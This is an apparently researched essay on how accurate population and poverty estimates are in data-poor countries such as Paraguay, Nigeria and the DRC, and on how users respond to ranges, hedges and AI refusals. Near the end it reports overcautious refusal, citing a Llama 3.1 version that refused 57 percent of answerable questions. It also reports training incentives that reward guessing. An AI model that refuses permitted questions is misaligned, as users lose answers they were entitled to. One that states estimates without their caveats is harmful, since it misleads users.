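A better audit would use measured figures from data-poor countries, such as Botswana's 2022 census total, and count only replies that deny the figure exists. It would also need a date, because a true denial can become false. If the DRC completes its census in 2027, a model trained before then and answering without looking anything up will still give 1984 as the year of the last census.

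## How accurate estimates are where nobody has counted

Nobody can check an estimate of the DRC's population until the census planned for 2027. Elsewhere, statisticians have sometimes published an estimate before a count or survey was done, and comparing the two shows how far off the estimate was. The errors range from 0.3 percent for Argentina's population to more than 50 percent for villages in the path of new reservoirs.

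### Three South American censuses

Paraguay, Brazil and Argentina all held censuses in 2022. The table compares the results with earlier projections, using figures from MercoPress's *Paraguay's population below 2015 projections, census shows* (2023), the Buenos Aires Times' *Brazil's census reveals population of 203 million, 10 million fewer than expected* and La Voz's *Censo 2022*.

| Country | Projected (millions) | Census result (millions) | Projection too high by |
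|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 7.45 | 6.11 | 22% |
| Brazil | 213.3 | 203 | 5% |
| Argentina | 46.2 | 46.04 | 0.3% |

Paraguay's shortfall was 1.34 million people, slightly less than the 1.4 million that Salisbury reports. The projection also had an older starting point than Salisbury suggests. The statisticians started from the 2002 census because they believed the 2012 census had missed 25.6 percent of the population, according to *Proyección de la Población por Sexo y Edad, según Departamento, 2000-2025*, published by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America.

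They had no independent count to support that belief. INE (2022), a presentation by Paraguay's statistics institute, notes that the 2012 coverage figure compares the number of people counted with the estimated population. The 2012 census counted just over 4.8 million people, and the estimate was 6.46 million. If the 2022 result is right, and the population grew over the decade but no faster than projected, Paraguay had between 5.3 and 6.1 million people in 2012. The census would then have missed between 9 and 21 percent of them, and the 6.46 million estimate would already have been too high.

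Emigration explains part of the error. The projection assumed that net migration would shrink toward zero, and its yearly figures add up to a loss of about 170,000 people between 2001 and 2022. An official quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Where did all the Paraguayans go?* (2023) said that nearly half a million had left since the turn of the millennium. The difference is about a quarter of the shortfall, before counting the children those emigrants would have had in Paraguay. MercoPress reported that the institute's director also said fertility had kept falling and there were fewer women than projected.

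The 2022 census may have missed people too. East View Geospatial, a data vendor, puts the census's coverage at 90.4 percent. If the published total left out everyone the census missed, the true population was about 6.8 million and the projection was only 10 percent too high. But City Population, a website that compiles census results, treats that total as already adjusted for them, which would make the projection 22 percent too high.

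The rough method that gave a range of 90 to 150 million for the DRC can also be tested on Paraguay. The method allowed for a 10 percent error in the starting census and an error of half a percentage point a year in growth. Applied to Paraguay's projection from 2002, it gives a range of about 6.5 to 8.6 million, which is above the census count of 6.11 million. The projection had the population growing by about 1.5 percent a year, but growth of only 0.5 percent from the same starting point would have matched the census. Allowing for a full point of error in the DRC's growth would widen its range to roughly 75 to 180 million. Paraguay made the news because its error was so large, so it is weak grounds for widening every range that much, though half a point is not a generous allowance.

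Newer data do not always give a better estimate. When fieldwork for Argentina's census ended in May 2022, the statistics office used online responses to announce a population of 47.3 million. That was 2.8 percent above the later result, while the office's older projection was almost exactly right.

### Nigeria's poverty rate

A poverty rate can go out of date much faster than a population total. Nigeria's 2018 household survey put the share of people in poverty at 34.2 percent. World Bank staff used GDP data to project that rate forward to 2022 and got 34.8 percent. A 2022 survey later put it at 41.8 percent, according to *The State of Development Data* (Prinsloo and Stacy, 2026).

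The World Bank's model projected that poverty would rise by 0.6 percentage points, but the surveys showed a rise of 7.6. An assistant that repeated the 2018 rate would have been almost as accurate. In a country of 200 million people, the seven-point gap is 14 million people, though that number also depends on a population estimate. Both surveys have sampling error, so the exact gap is uncertain.

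GDP can grow while poor households become worse off. Nigeria's GDP is also an uncertain input, since a new base year once raised the estimate by 89 percent.

The Nigerian projection covered only four years. Prinsloo and Stacy report that the latest poverty survey is more than five years old in nearly six out of ten low- and middle-income economies.

### Population maps at dam sites

Gridded population maps, such as WorldPop's, spread census-based totals over small squares, often between 100 metres and a kilometre wide.

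To find out how well the maps do in the countryside, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, used people whom governments had moved to make way for dams. Their comparison had five steps:

1. They took the number of people resettled for each of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, as national dam authorities had reported it to an international register.
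2. They matched each reservoir to its outline on a map, usually drawn from satellite images.
3. They chose population maps for a year five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside the outline.
4. They multiplied the result by 1.23, because the outlines were on average 18.8 percent smaller than the real reservoirs.
5. They compared the total for all sites with the total number of people resettled.

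All five maps showed far too few people:

| Map | Producer | Error | People on the map per 100 resettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | University of Southampton | −53% | 47 |
| GWP | Columbia University | −65% | 35 |
| GRUMP | Columbia University | −67% | 33 |
| LandScan | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | −68% | 32 |
| GHS-POP | European Commission | −84% | 16 |

The WorldPop map's error shrank from about −80 percent for 2000 to −32 percent for 2010. The study has no data after 2010, so it doesn't show how accurate today's maps are. It also didn't test Meta's map, although Salisbury's account implies that it did.

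The ranking of the maps is less certain than the overall shortfall. China has 203 of the 307 sites, and Láng-Ritter and colleagues found similar results overall when they left it out. But Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Billions uncounted?* that without China, GRUMP's error shrinks from −67 to −12 percent, while WorldPop's grows from −53 to −71 percent. This weakens Láng-Ritter and colleagues' advice to prefer WorldPop for large-scale work.

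Koebe and colleagues also question the timing of the maps. The Brombachsee project in Germany took almost 30 years to complete, and the authorities bought the settlements early on. A map for a few years before completion would correctly show few people there, but the study would count this as an error. Láng-Ritter and colleagues found that their results held with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion, but those are still too late for a project like Brombachsee.

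They also object that percentage errors mean little at tiny sites. Only about 13 people lived at Germany's Rothsee site, so a map showing 7 would be off by nearly half. This is a good reason to ignore the study's result for Germany, which comes from three dams and roughly 100 people. It matters less for the errors in the table, because the study calculated those from the total across all sites, which 13 people hardly affect.

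### Missing people or misplaced people

The people missing from the reservoir sites may still appear on the maps, a few kilometres away. Suppose a district has 10,000 inhabitants, 2,000 of them in a valley that later becomes a reservoir. If a map puts 800 people in the valley and 9,200 in the rest of the district, its valley figure is 60 percent too low even though its district total is correct.

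The map makers, including researchers from WorldPop and the European Commission, mainly reply that their models treat lakes and rivers as fixed and do not detect buildings that have since disappeared (Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, *Reply to*). A map of an earlier year can therefore show too few people where a reservoir now lies. The map makers estimate that reservoirs cause their maps to misplace less than 2 percent of the world's rural population.

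The dam study cannot show whether national totals are too low. Láng-Ritter and colleagues used versions of WorldPop, GWP and GRUMP that were adjusted to match UN estimates for each country. If one of these maps shows too few people at a dam site, either it shows too many elsewhere in the same country, or the UN estimate is too low, or both. The study cannot separate the two errors.

The dam researchers nevertheless asked whether world population estimates might be missing a significant part of humanity. Koebe and colleagues calculate that the study's results would mean between 1 and 2.6 billion uncounted people if they applied to all rural areas. The implied number is actually higher, because the study measures each error as a share of the people who really lived there. If an estimate of 3.24 billion rural people were 32 percent too low, the true number would be 3.24/0.68, or 4.76 billion,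 and 1.5 billion would be missing. An error of 53 percent would mean 3.7 billion missing, which is very hard to believe. The researchers have since added a note to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates*, saying that their study does not estimate the world total and that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

However, the map makers' reply does not show that the maps are accurate in other villages. The 2 percent covers only the effects of reservoirs. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the maps largely agree once the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. But the maps rely on much the same censuses, so they could agree and still all be wrong.

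The dispute matters most to an assistant when a user asks about a small place. A map's total for a province may be usable even if its figure for one valley is not, so the assistant should not give both with equal confidence.

### Children under five in Bauchi

Two maps can also disagree about much larger areas. Salisbury, who works for the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared estimates of the number of children under five in local government areas of Bauchi State in northern Nigeria. For Ganjuwa, Meta's map gave about 75,000 and WorldPop's about 160,000. Oks gives nearly the same figures for Ganjuwa, and 127,000 and 254,000 for the city of Bauchi, though the second pair probably refers to the local government area of the same name. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither includes a count that could show which map was closer.

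Even without a count, we know that when two estimates differ, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference. The two figures for Ganjuwa differ by 85,000 children, so at least one is off by 42,500 or more. A health official who ordered vaccines for the midpoint, 117,500 children, would be 42,500 doses short if WorldPop was right and have 42,500 left over if Meta was.

WorldPop's *Population mapping in Nigeria to support polio elimination* describes early vaccination efforts in northern Nigeria that relied on projections from the 2006 census. Teams ran out of vaccine in some places and wasted it in others. Their deliveries were a crude test of the projections, because the teams could compare the projected number of children with the number they found.

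Better local data are becoming available. WorldPop's *Modelled gridded population estimates for Nigeria 2025 (version 3.0)* (2025) combines satellite data with head counts from the national malaria programme in 2022 and 2023. GiveWell's *Atlas AI* (2026) describes a project to estimate the number of young children in four countries, partly from surveys that check how many households a health campaign reached. Researchers could use such head counts to test older maps that were not built from them.

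### What a model's hidden states add

Language models can also estimate statistics absent from their training data. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether a model contains more accurate estimates than the ones it gives in its answers.

They gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number each model wrote. They also recorded its hidden states, the internal values that a model calculates as it processes text. In the main tests, each sentence produced 4,096 of these values. The researchers then fitted a formula,

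estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*h*₁ + *b*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆,

where each *h* is a hidden value and each *b* is a weight learned from places where the true statistic is known. To make the test fair, they learned the weights in some US states and tested them in others, and did the same with regions elsewhere. The data covered 3,142 US counties, districts in Germany and the UK, regions of the European Union, and listed US companies.

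For common statistics such as population, the model's written answers were at least as accurate as the formula's estimates. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the formula was much more accurate. The written answers for these statistics clustered around a few values, as if the model were repeating a typical figure. A few dozen known examples were often enough to learn useful weights for the formula. A model trained to reason before answering gave better written answers than a comparable ordinary model, but still did worse than the formula.

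Buckmann and colleagues mainly measured whether the estimates put places in the right order. If three counties have unemployment rates of 3, 5 and 8 percent, estimates of 6, 10 and 16 percent get a perfect score. That might be enough for a ministry deciding which districts to help first, but not for someone asking for the unemployment rate. They also discarded written answers outside the expected range, such as unemployment above 50 percent, which makes the written answers look somewhat more accurate than they were.

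Health statisticians similarly use data from comparable countries to fill gaps, and both methods require that someone has already measured the statistic in places like the one in question. All the places tested have plenty of data, and weights learned from US counties might not work in Congolese provinces. Ordinary users could not apply the method to leading commercial models, because the providers do not reveal hidden states. Developers could, and the results suggest that a model can often support a better estimate than the first number it writes.

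### Predicted life satisfaction in 64 countries

A test with a wider range of countries found that models understate how much countries differ. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, used survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models each person's details, including income, health and country, and asked the models to predict that person's life satisfaction.

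The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, on a scale that runs up to 10. A simple regression, a linear formula that the researchers fitted to other answers from the same survey, was off by 1.37 points. Having those answers gave the regression an advantage that it would not have where nobody has done a survey. For a missing statistic, a regression fitted only to data from other countries would be a fairer comparison.

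The differences between countries matter more for national statistics. After adjusting for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 point above it. The models placed most countries within half a point of the US. They failed to predict the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted only slightly below-average satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Errors also tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

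Giving the models findings from poorly represented countries reduced the errors but did not remove them. The researchers used small or mid-sized models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Today's models are much more capable, so the exact errors are out of date. The pattern is still worth testing for, because an estimate that makes an unusual country look typical will seem plausible to anyone who does not know the country.

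Both studies tested single numbers, but an assistant that gives ranges needs a different test. A researcher could ask it for 95 percent ranges for 100 districts whose true values are known, and count how many ranges contain the true value. If only 60 do, the ranges are too narrow. The researcher could widen them all by the same factor until 95 contain the true value, then use that factor for districts nobody has measured. This correction works only if the unmeasured districts resemble the measured ones. An assistant could also pass the test by giving enormous ranges, so the researcher should compare the widths too.

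### Places that never get a count

Population estimates are probably worse for countries without a census than for those that eventually hold one. War, bad roads and weak government make a country harder to count and also leave demographers with poorer data on births, deaths and migration. Paraguay, Brazil and Argentina all held a census in 2022, while the DRC has not completed one since 1984. However, the cases people write about make estimates look less accurate than they usually are, because a projection that misses by a fifth is much more likely to make headlines than one that misses by 0.3 percent.

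Demographers could avoid the second problem by taking every country that held a census in both the 1980s and the 2020s, projecting the first count forward using only the data available at the time, and comparing the result with the second count. This would show how large errors usually are after about 40 years, though it would still leave out countries that did not hold a second census.

For those countries, when two estimates disagree, at least one of them must be off by half the gap or more. Salisbury reports that the UN forecast Nigeria's 2025 population as 281 million in 1990, 203 million in 2000 and 230 million in 2010. The first two forecasts differ by 78 million, so at least one was wrong by 39 million or more. Published estimates of the DRC's 2020 population run from 73 to 104 million, so at least one is off by 15.5 million or more.

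## What people do with ranges, caveats and refusals

Published estimates for data-poor countries can be wrong by millions, so an honest answer has to warn the user. The warning helps only if people notice it and act on it, and it might make them stop trusting whoever produced the number.

### Ranges and caveats on published numbers

Statisticians often fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

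In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table pools the four online experiments and compares the second and third groups with the first.

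| Added to the number | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A verbal caveat | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Each value is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, −0.55 means that a random reader of the caveat would trust the number less than a random reader of the bare figure about 65 times in 100. For the range, this would happen 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The range's effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

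On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no measurable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers had volunteered for a survey and already trusted the statisticians, so a range may reduce trust more among other audiences.

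Small changes in wording affected how readers responded to uncertainty. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make a number seem less certain, so an assistant that says "around 116.5 million" alerts almost no readers to the uncertainty. In the third experiment, a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust when it came with the central figure of 116,000. Trust did fall significantly when the same range appeared without a central figure, or when the uncertainty was written as "±99,000".

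When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not see the number as any more or less uncertain. People may therefore keep trusting a number given with a range partly because they don't take the range in. An assistant that puts the DRC's population at 90 to 150 million could make the width easier to grasp by adding that a vaccination programme would need two-thirds more doses at the top of the range than at the bottom.

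*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) largely replicated these results in a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, none of them in Africa. Participants read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The range lowered trust more in South Korea than elsewhere, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

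Their second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths with a forecast for the following week. Adding a range did not significantly affect trust in either number, which is encouraging for anyone presenting a population projection. But it also didn't make either number seem more uncertain, even though the forecast's range was 371 to 1,081 deaths a day.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on environmental health risks, in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 percent took it as the opposite. In a few small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a range confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

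These findings apply fairly well to missing statistics, because people were reacting to real estimates and nobody told them a true value. However, the caveat in these experiments was vague, whereas "the only census was in 1984" gives a reason for doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues left the effect of information about the quality of the evidence to future research. The experiments also measured trust rather than decisions, so they don't show whether a health official given a range would plan for both ends or use the middle.

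People also shouldn't place high trust in a weak number. They should trust a projection from a 1984 census less than British unemployment figures, so a caveat that makes them trust the projection less may be appropriate.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Experiments on AI answers come closer to what assistants do, but they nearly always use questions with known answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two groups of participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, regardless of whether they were right.

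| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "There is uncertainty, but..." | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge improved accuracy, mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong answers. The impersonal hedge produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. People who had no AI did best, although a more accurate AI would have changed that.

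The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure"), but not the impersonal one, also made people less willing to use the system again. People also seem to have inferred different causes from the two hedges. Among those who saw the impersonal version, 51.5 percent blamed the uncertainty on conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3 percent for the first-person version. Those who saw the first-person version were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations (20.7 percent against 7.4 percent). Each group had fewer than 100 people, but the results suggest that users can distinguish "I don't know" from "nobody has measured this".

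People may treat an answer the same way whether the speaker claims to be unsure or says that nobody can be sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 96 percent of participants would rely on an answer that began "I am certain it's", while 4 percent would rely on one that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The share was also 4 percent for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". Nearly all the paper's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

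### What models know and what readers think they know

A model can have useful information about its reliability that its answers don't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to judge from a model's written explanations alone how likely its answers were to be right. The study compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence.

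The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the judgements where the wording already matched. Participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, probably because most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

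This remedy does not suit estimates of the Congolese population, because it could pass a model's misplaced confidence on to the user. Length probably has the same effect here. Three paragraphs on how demographers project births and deaths could make a figure seem better founded without making it more accurate.

Citing sources may work better than explaining the answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

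### Whether a warning makes people check

Hedges led some of Kim and colleagues' participants to search the internet themselves. They reported doing so for 34 percent of the answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", compared with 23 percent of the unhedged answers in the same group.

More detailed warnings can lead people to check an answer less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers with no uncertainty scores, or with scores for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, or each word. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent for those who saw no scores, and clicked fewer links. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the displays improved accuracy.

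Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people judge an answer's reliability without leaving the page. An assistant that lists separate error margins for a census and a growth rate might have the same effect. The margins would be useful, but readers could also take them as proof that somebody had already checked the answer.

Hedging can make people much less likely to accept an AI's errors when they have little else to go on. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged moves in a puzzle from an AI's messages. They accepted 78.3 percent of wrong moves after generic messages and 36.4 percent after hedged ones. Letting people see the board reduced this only slightly further, to 30.1 percent. When the messages to hedge were chosen using a measure of the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 50.2 percent of wrong moves, so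 part of the benefit depended on hedging the right messages.

In all of these studies, people could in principle have found the right answer by checking. But no search will find a statistic that doesn't exist, so the assistant needs to say what is worth checking, such as the date of the last census.

### Why people prefer a wrong answer to none

Refusals are unpopular, even compared with false answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with AI answers. Some answers were correct and some were false, and in most groups some were refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

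| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction with a bare refusal (1 to 5) | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reason was a short phrase explaining that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. Giving this reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller improvement with four refusals could have been due to chance.

The damage did not spread to the other answers. Average satisfaction was 3.38 when the AI never refused and 3.21 when it refused twice and gave reasons. If we replace two answers out of 18 with refusals rated 1.91 and leave the rest at 3.38, the average is

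(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 ≈ 3.22,

so the refusals themselves account for almost the whole fall. People's overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly between groups either. Nor did refusing earn the AI any credit, since people did not rate its remaining answers as more accurate.

Nahar and colleagues warn that this preference could shape the models. Developers train models partly on human ratings, so if raters prefer a false answer to a refusal, training will reward guessing. Benchmark scoring creates the same incentive.

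Every question in this experiment had an answer, so each refusal left the user without one. "Nobody has measured this, but the UN projects 116.5 million" is true and gives the user a number. People might much prefer it to "I am unable to answer that question", but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What survives copying

A person who asks an assistant for a number may put it in a report, and a journalist or another AI system may then copy it from there.

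News organisations often leave out the uncertainty that their sources report. The UK's statistics office publishes margins of error for unemployment, but van der Bles and colleagues note that news reports, including the BBC's, commonly give the figure without them. For their experiment, the researchers had to add a range that readers would not normally have seen.

AI systems drop qualifications too. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models tested stated results more broadly than the originals had, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

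In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. The difference in frequency is smaller than that. If human summaries overgeneralised 20 percent of the time, for example, their odds would be 0.25. The odds for AI summaries would then be 1.21, which is a rate of about 55 percent, less than three times the human rate. Peters and Chin-Yee studied limits on scientific conclusions, such as which patients a result applies to, so their figures don't measure how often a numerical range disappears.

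The Prostobank page credits a UN projection to the last Congolese census, which shows how copying can distort a figure. Somebody replaced the most important caveat, that the figure was not a count, with the claim that it was.

Ranges can get lost through repeated copying even if most writers keep them. If each writer in a chain keeps the range 70 percent of the time, the chance that it survives three copies is 0.7³, or about 34 percent.

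Researchers could measure how often models keep caveats and ranges when they summarise text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) sets out a test for medical notes, in which a model summarises a note for another clinician or rewrites it for the patient. The test counts how often "possible" stays possible, becomes definite, or becomes more doubtful. For statistics, researchers could give models 100 estimates with ranges, ask for a summary, and count the ranges that remain.

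Until then, an assistant can make its caveats harder to remove. People can easily omit a footnote or a separate sentence when they copy a figure, but "between 90 and 150 million" doesn't give them a single estimate to copy. However, a range without a central estimate is one of the formats that lowered readers' trust in the number. Rounding the estimate, for example to "115 million", is safer because anyone who copies the figure also copies the rounding.

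### Who loses from refusals and who from confident errors

Language models have learned far fewer statistics about poor countries than about rich ones, so any rule about when to answer affects users differently depending on which countries they ask about.

One argument against caution is that it would leave people asking about poor countries with less help. An assistant that refuses to answer whenever it is unsure will refuse more often about Nigeria than about the UK, and some of the answers it withholds will be right. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered but refused 57 percent of the questions that had answers. A Nigerian official may also have fewer alternatives than a British one, because Nigerian figures are often in long PDF reports. Repeated refusals could also lead people to think that nothing is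 known about the country, which Cho and colleagues feared would happen with North Korea.

The other side is that confident errors mislead these same users, who may find it harder to check. Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the harm. When the AI was right, unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points compared with having no AI. When it was wrong, they lowered it by 31.7 points. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, it does more good than harm when

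10.6 × *a* > 31.7 × (1 − *a*),

which requires *a* to be above about 75 percent. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the gain was 12.3 points and the loss 16.9, so the threshold falls to about 58 percent.

The best models tested in *NaijaFacts* correctly answered 66 to 79 percent of questions about the UK and the US, but at most 31 percent of those about Nigeria. If the thresholds applied to these questions, unhedged answers could sometimes help people asking about the UK or the US, but even hedged answers would harm people asking about Nigeria. This is a large extrapolation, because the thresholds come from yes-or-no medical questions that people could research online, and a Nigerian fertility rate may be harder to find without an assistant.

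When a model knows more about one country than another, no single confidence threshold can give both countries the same error rate and the same refusal rate. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions about the UK, 50 of them correctly, and 22 of 100 about Nigeria, 20 of them correctly. About 9 percent of its answers are wrong for both countries, but it refuses 45 questions about the UK and 78 about Nigeria. To answer 55 questions about Nigeria too, it would have to answer 33 more. If it has already given every right answer it knows, all 33 will be wrong, and its error rate for Nigeria will rise to 64 percent. Letting the model look figures up could ease this conflict.

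There is little direct evidence about the people this dispute concerns. The experiments by Kim, Steyvers, Nahar, Villavicencio and their colleagues used only participants in the United States. A user in Kinshasa who knows that official figures are unreliable might take a caveat more seriously than an American would, or might be so used to caveats that another makes no difference.

The dispute about refusals is mainly over statistics that exist but that the model hasn't learned, because a refusal leaves the user without a figure that exists. When nobody has measured a quantity, an assistant that declines to give an exact number isn't withholding a correct answer. It can still fail the user if it doesn't offer published estimates, a range or the reason the quantity hasn't been measured.
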